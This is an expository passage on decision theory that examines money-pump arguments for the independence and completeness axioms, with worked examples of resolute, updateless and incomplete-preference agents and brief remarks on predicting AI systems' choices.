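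Under Savage's definition, we find which of the two bets such a person prefers, given that the ball is not yellow, by making both bets pay the same amount on yellow and seeing which one the person prefers. The person prefers red if that amount is nothing and black if it is $100, so they have no single preference given that the ball is not yellow. Preference given an event is not well defined without the sure-thing principle, which guarantees that what happens outside the event never changes which bet the person prefers.

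Savage's definition concerns what the agent prefers now, but dynamic consistency and separability extend it to later choices. Suppose the agent learns that event B is true and must choose between *f* and *g*. Dynamic consistency requires its choice to match the policy it judged best before it learned anything. Separability requires that the choice not depend on what it would have received if B had been false. Both conditions can hold in every decision tree with this structure only if the agent has a single preference given B and acts on it once it learns B. Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2010) accordingly treats violations of the sure-thing principle as a source of dynamic inconsistency.

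This means that an agent that satisfies all of Savage's postulates must, after learning B, choose as if it had updated by conditionalization and kept its utilities. When it compares the expected utilities of *f* and *g* given B, the states outside B contribute equally to both sides and cancel, leaving only the states in B. Dividing both sides by P(B) does not change which is larger, and it turns each weight P(*s*) into P(*s*)/P(B). These new weights add up to one and are the probabilities that conditionalization gives.

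Suppose an agent gives Ash a 0.5 chance of winning a race, Birch 0.3 and the other horses 0.2, and values money in proportion to the amount. If it hears that Ash has lost, but not who won, it can buy a ticket for 55p that pays £1 if Birch won. Before the race, planning to buy in that case has an expected gain of 0.3 × 45p − 0.2 × 55p = 2.5p, so the agent plans to buy. After it hears the news, conditionalization raises Birch's probability to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The ticket's expected gain is then 0.6 × 45p − 0.4 × 55p = 5p, so the agent buys as planned. If it had instead raised Birch's probability only to 0.5, it would expect to lose 5p on the ticket and would abandon its plan to buy.

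Conversely, conditionalization ensures dynamic consistency as long as the agent's attitudes to risk do not change (Siniscalchi 2011). The condition matters because the agent whose taste in drinks changes between Monday and Tuesday would still be inconsistent even if it updated correctly.

The division by P(B) fails if the agent gave B a probability of zero. Hammond allows only trees in which every chance event has a positive probability, because otherwise the agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries. Choosing between lotteries X and Y on a branch with zero probability makes no difference to the overall lottery, so the agent would have to be indifferent between policies that differ only there. Since its choices must exactly match its plans, it would also have to be indifferent between X and Y, which could be any two lotteries. The derivation therefore doesn't constrain what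 an agent does after an event to which it had given zero probability.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

An agent that violates independence can deal with the conflict in several ways. A naive chooser picks the best policy from each point on and takes the first step, without considering whether it will follow the rest. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them. It uses backward induction, working out what it would do at the last choice point, treating that as settled, and then moving to the choice before it. Siniscalchi (2010) calls this "consistent planning", and the approach goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. Economists usually interpret it as a game between one person's successive selves. A resolute chooser keeps to the policy it chose at the start, and so gives up separability.

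In Yudkowsky's example, a naive agent pays a cent to move the switch to B and another to move it back. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would move the switch back, so it leaves the switch at A and pays nothing. A critic of the Allais preferences therefore needs a money pump that works against agents who look ahead.

Gustafsson constructs a money pump for any agent that prefers X to Y but reverses its preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery. We can build an example from the Allais numbers. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million when these are its only options, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. It holds a ticket that has an 11% chance of turning into the 10/11 chance of $5 million and is otherwise worth nothing. The agent knows that if the ticket turns into that gamble, a trader will offer it $1 million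 in exchange. At the start, the trader also offers to cancel that later offer for $100.

| Policy | With probability 0.11 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel the offer | 10/11 chance of $5 million, less $100 | Nothing, less $100 |
| Pay nothing, later accept the swap | $1 million | Nothing |
| Pay nothing, later refuse the swap | 10/11 chance of $5 million | Nothing |

The sophisticated agent reasons backward from the last choice. If the swap comes up, it will prefer the million and accept, so paying nothing now gives it an 11% chance of $1 million. Paying $100 gives it a 10% chance of $5 million. It prefers the second option, as long as $100 is too small to change this preference, so it pays. Its policy is dominated *ex ante*, meaning as judged before any uncertainty is resolved. Paying nothing and refusing the swap would have given it the same gamble and left it $100 richer whatever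 happened.

A naive agent does better in this tree. It plans to refuse the swap, so it keeps its $100. If the swap comes up, it accepts. This breaks its plan, but no policy dominates the result.

If an agent instead prefers the gamble when the two options are offered on their own, it has the same problem in the tree with the fixed prize of $1 million. There, it would pay to stop someone from offering it the gamble later.

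Gustafsson has another money pump for the Allais preferences that works even if the agent has no preference between the million and the gamble on their own. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two lotteries the agent will hold.

| Coin | Lottery at first | Lottery after a paid swap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Tails | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | $1 million for certain |

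After the toss, an agent with Allais preferences will pay for the swap whichever way the coin lands. But before the toss, both columns give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, so the swaps cost money without changing the overall odds. If each swap costs $2, an agent that looks ahead will pay $1 before the toss to prevent them, although it could have refused every offer for free.

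In both trees, paying at the start ends the series of offers, which avoids a common objection to backward induction. The objection is that in some trees, an agent can predict its later choices only by assuming that it would still choose rationally after an irrational choice, which is questionable. In these two trees, Gustafsson needs to assume only that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as it has made no irrational choice.

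The lottery-ticket pump works only against agents whose preferences reverse outright. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom also rules out an agent that prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two mixtures. To extend the argument to this agent, Gustafsson adds the assumptions that preferences are transitive and that making one possible prize worse makes the whole lottery worse. Both assumptions are plausible even for someone who dislikes risk.

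A more serious objection is that the dominating policy was never available. The agent could not make its later self refuse the swap, so paying $100 was the best it could do. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the agent's preferences, but replies that he is criticizing those preferences, because they prevent the agent from carrying out the better policy. This reply works only if the agent's later choice depends solely on the options it then has. His argument therefore supports the premise that incoherent agents are liable to choose dominated strategies, but only for agents that satisfy separability.

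### Must an agent be ready for every tree?

The assumption that only outcomes and probabilities matter has some intuitive support. Hammond quotes an example that Savage used when reflecting on his own Allais preferences. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, because the extra amount seems small next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend that much on a radio. He would have the same car, radio and bank balance in either case, so it is hard to see why the order should matter. But the strength of the assumption depends on how the outcomes are described. Hammond requires the description to include everything relevant to the agent's choices, and if this includes disappointment, the Allais preferences may not violate independence.

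Separability is harder to defend. Hammond calls it "entirely natural" and points out that even a naive agent with changing tastes satisfies it. Sophisticated agents satisfy it too, but a resolute agent deliberately violates it to follow the policy it ranked highest. Hammond's point about naive agents does not show that the resolute agent is making a mistake.

Hammond also requires the agent's behaviour to be defined for every finite tree with positive probabilities. The derivation needs this so that we can choose any X, Y, Z and *p* and build the matching tree. An agent with Allais preferences that only makes single, isolated choices would never have to break a policy or pay a trader. Gustafsson acknowledges a related limit. His argument assumes that the trees in his pumps are possible, and someone could reject this if certain outcomes cannot occur in the required order.

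The usual reply is that an agent must be prepared for decision trees it has not faced. Gustafsson defends this by arguing that whether an agent is rational should not depend on which situations it happens to face, so it doesn't matter how unlikely a money pump is. He adds that his arguments are not meant to show that violating the axioms is likely to have bad effects.

This reply helps in criticising an agent's preferences, but it gives little help in predicting what an AI system will do. Prediction needs the practical version of the reply, which is that an agent in a varied environment does not know which trees it will face, so it benefits from a policy that works in most of them. The strength of this version depends on how often the agent faces trees in which its preferences lead to a loss, how large the losses are, and how hard it is to remove the weakness. Such trees can arise without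 a cunning trader. For example, someone who pays a fee to lock away their savings because they expect to be tempted to spend them is in much the same position as the agent that pays $100.

Real agents also cannot plan for every decision tree. Hammond accepts that even a rational decision maker must use a limited model of what might happen, so it may face consequences it could not have predicted. His 2022 theory covers only regrets that the agent could have foreseen within its model, and he leaves trees that grow unexpectedly to later work.

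## Can an agent avoid losses by choosing its whole policy in advance?

An agent that violates independence can still avoid dominated results by choosing a whole policy at the start and carrying it out. It only has to rank every dominated policy below the one that dominates it, so that no available policy dominates the one it ranks highest. This is compatible with Hammond's derivation, because the agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up separability. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, therefore describes independence as sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation.

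### One agent, three ways of choosing

Suppose an agent values a policy at its mean payoff minus 1/80 of the payoff's variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between 10 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 24.

| Option | Mean | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
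| Before the toss: plan to take the 10 | 5 | 25 | 4.6875 |
| Before the toss: plan to gamble | 6 | 108 | 4.65 |
| After tails: take the 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After tails: gamble | 12 | 144 | 10.2 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers the plan to take the 10, but after tails it prefers to gamble if it considers only what is still possible. Before the toss, the difference between the average payoffs on heads and tails adds to the variance, and gambling widens that difference from 10 to 12. After tails, the difference no longer adds to the variance because heads is no longer possible.

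The best plan therefore depends on what heads pays. If heads paid 10 instead of nothing, the agent would plan to gamble, because that plan would score 10.0875 and the plan not to gamble would score 10. For any payoff *h* on heads, the formula gives the plan to gamble a lead of (*h* − 3)/80, so the agent plans to gamble only if heads pays more than 3.

Two traders can test how the agent handles the conflict. Before the toss, the first offers to remove the gamble for a fee of 0.03. The second has already arranged for the agent to receive the gamble on tails. Before the toss, he offers to replace the gamble with the certain 10 for 0.03, and after tails he offers to swap the gamble back in for 0.10.

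| Agent | With the first trader | With the second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses, then gambles after tails | Pays 0.03, then another 0.10 after tails |
| Sophisticated | Pays 0.03 and gets the 10 after tails | Pays nothing and gambles after tails |
| Resolute | Refuses and takes the 10 after tails | Pays 0.03 and keeps the 10 after tails |

The second trader profits from the naive agent, which ends up with the gamble it started with, less 0.03 on heads and 0.13 on tails. The first trader profits from the sophisticated agent, which knows it would gamble after tails and so will pay up to 0.0375 to stop itself, although it could have taken the 10 for free. The resolute agent never follows a dominated policy. It pays the second trader 0.03, but in that tree it has no free way to get the 10.

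An agent that uses resolute choice can still choose a dominated policy if it ranks policies badly. An agent that values options by mean minus variance/80 would turn down a free ticket with a 1% chance of paying 100, because the formula values the ticket at about −0.24 and refusing it at 0. Refusing is dominated, even though the agent never changes its mind. The formula ranks dominated options correctly only while no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 40, which is true throughout this section's example.

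### Resolute and updateless choice

Resolute choice goes back to the philosopher Edward McClennen, author of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent follows its plan without re-evaluating it, so after tails it takes the 10, even though it would gamble if offered the same choice without a coin toss first. People do something similar when they keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

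The economist Mark Machina gave a different justification in 1989. He argued that a risk the agent has already borne may still matter to its later choices, even if the bad outcome did not happen. An agent that has just faced an even chance of getting nothing may therefore choose differently from one that has faced no risk. On this view, the agent prefers the 10 after tails, so it needs no resolve to take it.

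In Machina's best-known example, which Gustafsson discusses, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Once the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother prefers to give the treat to Abigail. This seems reasonable, even though she was indifferent between the same two options before the toss. Gustafsson replies that the outcomes have changed, because Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. Once we describe the outcomes this way, the mother's choice depends only on what is still possible.

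His reply works well for the mother, who cares about fairness, but it is less convincing for the mean-minus-variance agent, which cares only about how its payoffs are distributed. For this agent, receiving 10 is the same outcome no matter what it would have received had the coin landed heads.

An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its initial probabilities and follows it whatever it later observes. In the coin example it acts as the resolute agent does, but it doesn't need to have made a plan. If it first considers the toss after the coin has landed, it works out which policy it would have chosen beforehand and follows it.

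### A single choice of policy

In a 2022 reply to the online question *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant called the concept of expected utility maximisation "a mistake". He said the mistake occurs in a step of Yudkowsky's Allais example, where the agent sees the coin land and from then on considers only its 90% chance of $5 million. He wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes or implies that an agent stops caring about the possible worlds in which it observed something different. He added that reflectively stable agents, which would not want to change how they choose, are updateless.

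The claim is accurate for the arguments from loss, since separability makes the agent disregard heads after tails. It doesn't fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which includes no observations and simply assumes independence. The point about stability matters for Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will become coherent. Before the toss, the sophisticated agent would pay up to 0.0375 to become resolute. If it can rewrite itself, it can remove its weakness by becoming resolute and still keep preferences that no utility function fits.

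In the discussion that followed, Vladimir Nesov made a stronger claim. He argued that coherence is a relation between several choices, but an updateless agent makes only one, when it picks its policy. To find out whether the agent satisfies independence, we would have to ask what it would choose if someone prohibited most of its policies just before it decided, which never happens. He concluded that nothing forces the agent to maximise expected utility, even over policies. Garrabrant agreed, and said he did not think that rational agents will or should converge on having a utility function. Nesov was more cautious, and thought that some kind of coherence belongs in any decision theory and that expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness is.

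The coin example supports Nesov's argument. If the utility of 0 is 0, the plan to take the 10 when heads pays nothing fits any utility function that gives 10 more than half the utility of 24. The plan to gamble when heads pays 10 requires 10 to have less than half the utility of 24. Each plan fits some utility function, so they conflict only when combined. An agent that makes a single choice for its whole existence would face only one of these decision trees.

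Garrabrant's example of reasonable preferences that violate independence is a married couple, whom he treats as one agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob cares more, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like California much better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job, because he already had a good chance of getting what he wanted.

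Garrabrant's rule takes the geometric mean of the two people's expected utilities, which gives the same ranking as multiplying them. The following utilities are invented to fit his description.

| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Coin flip between Atlanta and Boston | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
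| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.368 |

California has a utility of 1 for Bob and 0.4 for Alice. The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they reverse this preference when each city is mixed with the same chance of California. They also prefer a coin flip between the two cities to the certainty of either one. No agent that maximises expected utility over these outcomes would do this, because the coin flip's expected utility is the average of the two cities' utilities and so cannot exceed both.

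A trader might wait until Bob fails to get the job and then offer the couple Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. They refuse, because they still count the worlds in which Bob got his wish. Critics have replied, as Gustafsson did about the mother, that the outcomes should include whether Bob got the job offer, and that an ordinary utility function can then represent the choice. Another objection is that Bob could compensate Alice and leave both better off, but Garrabrant assumes that no efficient compensation is possible.

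### Could independence still hold among policies?

An agent can give up separability and still maximize expected utility. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* argued that an updateless agent may seem to violate independence in its separate actions yet satisfy it in choosing a policy. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, recalled in the same discussion that his first account of it, in 2009, also used expected utility to deal with mathematical uncertainty, though a note called this a temporary placeholder. But the resolute mean-minus-variance agent shows that choosing whole policies doesn't guarantee independence among them, so independence needs a separate argument.

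Benja Fallenstein gave one in 2012, which the post discusses at length. She imagined a genie that considers every complete plan for what to do in every conceivable situation and picks the best one for you. She then compared independence to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a course of action more attractive than it is now, and the other result would make it no less attractive, then you should already find it more attractive.

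The mean-minus-variance agent breaks a version of this rule. It ranks the plan to gamble above the plan to take the 10 after tails and equal to it after heads, but below it before the toss. This seems odd, but the ranking "after tails" assumes that heads no longer counts, which an agent in Machina's position denies. Fallenstein's rule therefore restates separability in an appealing way and gives no independent reason to accept it.

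The post objects that the genie stands outside time, while real agents make decisions in sequence. Another commenter pointed out that this objection applies equally to resolute and updateless agents, which also choose among complete plans as if from outside time.

### What does a resolute agent prefer after tails?

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how it works. If the agent still prefers the gamble after tails but takes the 10 because of its plan, it is choosing against its preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about. A defender could reply that following the plan is better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but after tails the alternative to the 10 is the gamble, which the agent prefers.

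Perhaps adopting the plan changed the agent's preferences, so that it now prefers the 10. In that case the agent avoided a loss by giving up its original preferences, which is what a critic of those preferences would advise. Or perhaps adopting the plan made it unable to gamble. Gustafsson compares this to Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or free. The original tree doesn't include the option of being bound. We can add it, but we can also put a price on it. Suppose binding itself costs the agent 0.05 and the first trader still charges 0.03 to remove the gamble. Being bound is worth only 0.0375 to the agent, less than the price, so it pays the trader instead, as the sophisticated agent did.

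The agent might also care about keeping to its plans. Its options after tails are then "10, having kept the plan" and "the gamble, having broken it", and it can prefer the first without conflict. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply. He compares this to caring about a sunk cost.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, is more sympathetic to such agents. Money-pump arguments use decision trees in which the same outcome appears at several points. If an outcome must include everything the agent cares about, and the agent cares about how it got there, these trees may be impossible. To avoid this problem, Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money. If a rule makes this agent lose money it could have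 kept, the rule is bad for that agent and so isn't a good general rule. This test is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the resolute agent, which can care only about money and still never make such a loss.

The main disagreement is about what the agent's preference after tails may depend on. Gustafsson's dilemma assumes that the agent prefers the gamble when it considers only the options still open. Machina's agent has no such preference to override or revise, because its ranking of the two options has always depended on the payoff for heads. Calling this ranking irrational requires assuming separability. Gustafsson's arguments therefore count heavily against an agent that accepts separability but hopes to avoid its consequences by sticking to a plan, and much less against an agent that never accepted separability.

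The philosopher Johanna Thoma reached a similar conclusion by separating two standards for whether an agent serves its ends. Under the first, the agent should bring about whichever of its present options it now prefers, while under the second it should serve its preferences among the options it had at the start. According to Gustafsson's account of her argument, a money pump relies on the first standard to predict the agent's later choice and on the second to criticise the result. The two conflict after tails, when the agent should take the gamble under the first and the 10 under the second. Gustafsson replies that an agent forced to break one of them is irrational, and that agents with expected-utility preferences never face this conflict. But he assumes that both standards are binding, and a resolute agent accepts only the second.

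### When does the policy start?

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* pointed out that resolute choice requires the agent to fix its policy at a particular moment, and that this moment can look arbitrary except in examples that start when the game starts. Gustafsson's arguments do not cover this problem.

Adding an earlier stage to the coin example shows how much depends on it. Suppose the agent first enters a draw with an even chance of winning 20. If it wins, the game ends, and if it doesn't, the coin is tossed. The agent did not win, and the coin has landed tails.

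| When the agent fixed its policy | Value of taking the 10 | Value of gambling | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 11.64 | 11.71 | Gambles |
| After the draw, before the toss | 4.6875 | 4.65 | Takes the 10 |
| After tails | 10 | 10.2 | Gambles |

Three agents with the same formula, probabilities and current options act differently because they started at different times. An agent with a fixed utility function would choose the same way in all three cases.

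An updateless agent chooses its policy using its initial probabilities, whether or not it made a plan at the time. This rule is definite, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on risks that passed long ago. An artificial agent may have a natural starting point, such as the moment its designers switched it on, but anyone predicting its choices would need to know that starting point and which risks it has faced since. This is a more serious problem for forecasting than the charge of irrationality, because an agent can be hard to predict without making any mistake by its own standards.

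### The dispute over long-run growth

*On The Independence Axiom* claims that an agent can safely violate independence, and also recommends abandoning expected utility altogether as a description of people, AI systems and possible superintelligences. Its case relies partly on the Allais preferences, which it defends as a sensible response to the whole risk. It argues that a large safety net lets you take more risk with the rest. The mean-minus-variance agent behaves this way, since it plans to gamble only when heads pays more than 3. But as a commenter noticed, the Allais preferences show the opposite pattern. People choose the safe million when the fixed prize is $1 million, and the gamble when it is nothing.

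The argument about Ellsberg's urn is also weak. According to the post, a bettor who cares about long-run growth does worse on average with unknown odds, because the growth rate curves downward as a function of the probability *p* of winning. But the post's formula for the growth rate when betting a fraction *f* of wealth, *p* × log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *f*), is a straight line in *p* for any fixed *f*. Averaging over the possible urns therefore gives the same growth rate as the known probability.

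The post also cites several theories that relax independence as evidence that the axiom is too strong. Thornley objected in the comments that two of them, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should. He noted that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of rank-dependent utility as a standard of rationality.

The post's most original claim is that maximising long-run growth is a natural form of resolute choice. It draws on ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters that evaluates gambles by how one person's wealth grows over time. In one example from the discussion, a bettor faces many rounds of a fair coin toss, gaining 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Staking everything multiplies wealth by 1.05 per round on average. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5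 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long series the bettor almost certainly loses nearly everything. If the bettor instead stakes a quarter of their wealth each round, a win and a loss multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, a small gain. The Kelly criterion, a rule for finding the stake with the highest long-run growth, gives a quarter for this bet.

Critics replied that an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would make the same bets, and such an agent satisfies independence by construction. The growth maximiser also needs no resolve to keep to its plan, because if it reconsiders after a win or a loss, it still finds it best to stake a quarter of its wealth. One critic asked for a case in which the agent follows its plan even though reconsidering would lead it to do something else. The coin bets contain no such case, and following a plan proves little by itself, because agents that maximise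 expected utility do this too.

The post's author replied that an agent following ergodicity economics and one with logarithmic utility differ when gains add up instead of compounding. The first then ignores risk and maximises the average gain, while the second remains cautious. Suppose each has 100 and can take an even chance of winning 60 or losing 50. The average gain is 5, so the first agent accepts. The second refuses because the bet lowers its expected utility, as 1.6 × 0.5 is less than 1. Critics accepted that the agents might differ over large bets, but doubted that risking half one's wealth is a good way to maximise growth. For small bets, logarithmic utility is almost a straight line, so the two agents nearly agree.

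Even where they differ, it isn't clear that the growth maximiser violates independence. The same bet leads to different final lotteries depending on whether the gains compound or add up, and independence allows an agent to treat different lotteries differently. The author replied that the growth maximiser cares about the process as well as the final wealth. It could then rank two options differently even if they gave the same final wealth with the same probabilities. This would conflict with an assumption the theorem makes before independence, that only outcomes and their probabilities matter.

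The author also offered the growth maximiser as an answer to Gustafsson, arguing that it prefers the same strategy at every point and so never acts against its preferences or has to revise them. This is true for compounding bets, but an agent with logarithmic utility avoids the dilemma in the same way. The mean-minus-variance agent is a better test, because its plan conflicts with its later preference unless it still counts the payoff on heads after the coin lands tails.

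## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid losses over time?

The agents in the previous section could compare any two policies, as the completeness axiom requires. An agent that violates completeness cannot fit the expected-utility formula. Thornley, writing as EJT, adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. If an advanced agent can leave some options unranked without losing anything, those money pumps do not show that it must satisfy the other axioms either.

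### Gaps and indifference

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. Any improvement to one option, however small, makes an indifferent agent prefer that option, whereas an agent with a gap still has no preference after some small improvement. Savage's tiny bonus was a test for this difference.

Thornley gives an example of each. Someone who has no preference between two pots that each hold ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

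An agent that must choose will choose something, but that doesn't make its preferences complete. If it takes the egg one day and the album the next, it may be indifferent between them or have a gap in its preferences. We need a third option to tell which. Thornley (2025) gives an example in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but he always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent this pattern, because it would have to give pistachio the same number as both kinds of mint and also give the two mints different numbers.

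Choices made with incomplete preferences can easily look like mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a machine that learns a person's preferences from her choices. If she has to choose between two options she cannot compare, she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again, and the machine will treat her as less than fully rational.

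### A pump that does not force the agent

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for incomplete preferences in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Suppose an agent owns the egg. It prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, and has a preferential gap between the album and each of these. It knows that a trader will offer the album for the egg, and then offer the egg back for the album plus a dollar.

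| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | Egg |
| Accept the first swap, refuse the second | Album |
| Accept both swaps | Egg, less $1 |

Accepting both swaps is dominated. The agent's preferences allow each swap but do not require either, so it can refuse one without acting against any preference. In the pump for cyclic preferences, by contrast, the agent preferred what it received at every step.

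Thornley therefore proposes that an agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped the egg for the album has turned down the egg. The egg minus a dollar is strictly worse than the egg, so the agent keeps the album.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its later choices by backward induction.

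1. If B and C were both worse than A, the agent would foresee this and take A. So if it goes on, at least one of them is not worse than A.
2. The rule can conflict with the agent's preferences only by excluding an option that the agent prefers to the one left. Suppose it excludes B, because B is worse than A, and the agent prefers B to C.
3. Then C is worse than B, and B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. This contradicts step 1.

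The same reasoning works with more options. Anything worse than an excluded option is also excluded, so the agent never has to pass over an option for a worse one.

The proof assumes the agent knows in advance what it will be offered. If the agent gives up the egg expecting the album, and then finds that it can have only the egg less a dollar, the rule leaves it no permitted option. Thornley answers that such a loss comes from the agent's ignorance and is not evidence against its preferences.

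The rule violates separability, because the agent has to remember what it turned down. An agent offered the album or the egg minus a dollar with no earlier choices behind it may take either, but one that has just given up the egg must keep the album. This violation is milder than the resolute agent's in the coin example, because here the agent's past choices affect what it does only when its preferences leave the choice open. The agent therefore avoids Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute agents, which is that they must either override their preferences or change them.

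Gustafsson could still object that it is irrational to let a choice depend on the past. Thornley replies that this hardly matters for an artificial agent, because its designers only need to know whether it can make a plan and stick to it.

### A general result

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) extends the argument to decision trees with chance events. It represents the agent by one set of probabilities and several utility functions. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another only when every function gives it at least as much expected utility. For example, one function might give the egg 10 and the album 8, and another might give the egg 8 and the album 10. The agent then does not rank the egg against the album, but it still ranks the egg above the egg less a dollar, because both functions give the egg more utility. Its preferences satisfy independence, because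 each function's ranking does. The result therefore shows that an agent can safely do without completeness, but not that it can also do without independence.

Petersen also assumes that the agent's preferences don't change, and that no chain of "at least as good" comparisons containing a strict preference leads from an option back to itself. The second condition is weaker than transitivity.

Under his choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, at each choice point the agent discards any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan. It also discards any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may pick any remaining plan that was not worse than some other plan at an earlier point. In the pump, once an agent has accepted the album, its current preferences allow it to keep the album or swap back. The rule excludes swapping back because, at the start, swapping twice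 was worse than keeping the egg.

Petersen calls an agent exploitable if its preferences compel it to accept a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if they never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Without uncertainty, an agent avoids exploitation even if it never looks ahead, but it needs both foresight and the new rule to be opportunistic. Petersen proves the following for any finite tree.

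| Type of chooser | Does it avoid dominated plans? |
|---|---|
| Naive | Yes, if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated | Yes, even without this condition |
| Resolute | Yes, because it carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start |

The naive agent with Allais preferences paid two cents for nothing because it changed its ranking of plans once the coin landed. Under Petersen's assumptions, re-evaluating plans does a naive agent no harm, because a plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable at every later point, and any plan the agent finds acceptable later was also acceptable at the start.

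### The case for completing preferences

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, claim that an agent with incomplete preferences does better, by its own original preferences, if it commits in advance to a more complete ranking. This was a change of mind for John Wentworth, who had argued four years earlier that such an agent could refuse to trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy, without losing anything.

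In one example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3, while John values them at 2, 3 and 1. As a single agent, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of these. John will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David will refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni, although the two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

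Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether the contract helps both of them depends on how often each offer comes up. In a simplified version with a single offer, they start with mushroom a quarter of the time and can swap it for anchovy. The rest of the time, they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

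| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his veto, David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The full contract is bad for David because he loses too much anchovy. The randomised contract keeps the chance of anchovy at 3/4 and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, so both of them gain.

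Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. The agent adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. The first change makes C more frequent and the second makes it less frequent, so the agent can choose probabilities that keep C's frequency the same while replacing some A with B. If no such trio of options exists, the options fall into groups that the agent can rank, and a utility function can represent the ranking by assigning each group a number. They conclude that an agent has a reason to keep changing its preferences until a utility function can represent them.

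Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and they name several weaknesses. The argument requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process might do the looking ahead, which would make the argument relevant to AI systems that don't look ahead when they trade.

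However, the loss in the pizza example comes from how the agent chooses when it has no preference between two options. John and David keep what they have whenever they lack a joint preference. Thornley's agent may accept a trade in such cases, and Petersen's agent compares whole plans before the first offer. If Petersen's agent can randomise, it will not choose the policy in the first row of the table, because both utility functions rank the policy in the last row higher, so it gets the gain without a contract. Thornley also points out that an agent cannot always keep what it has, because some sets of options include no obvious status quo.

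### How much incompleteness is left?

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule just completes its preferences at the start. It picks one of several acceptable plans, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied by distinguishing what an agent's preferences permit from what it happens to do. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but its preferences equally permitted walking to the water.

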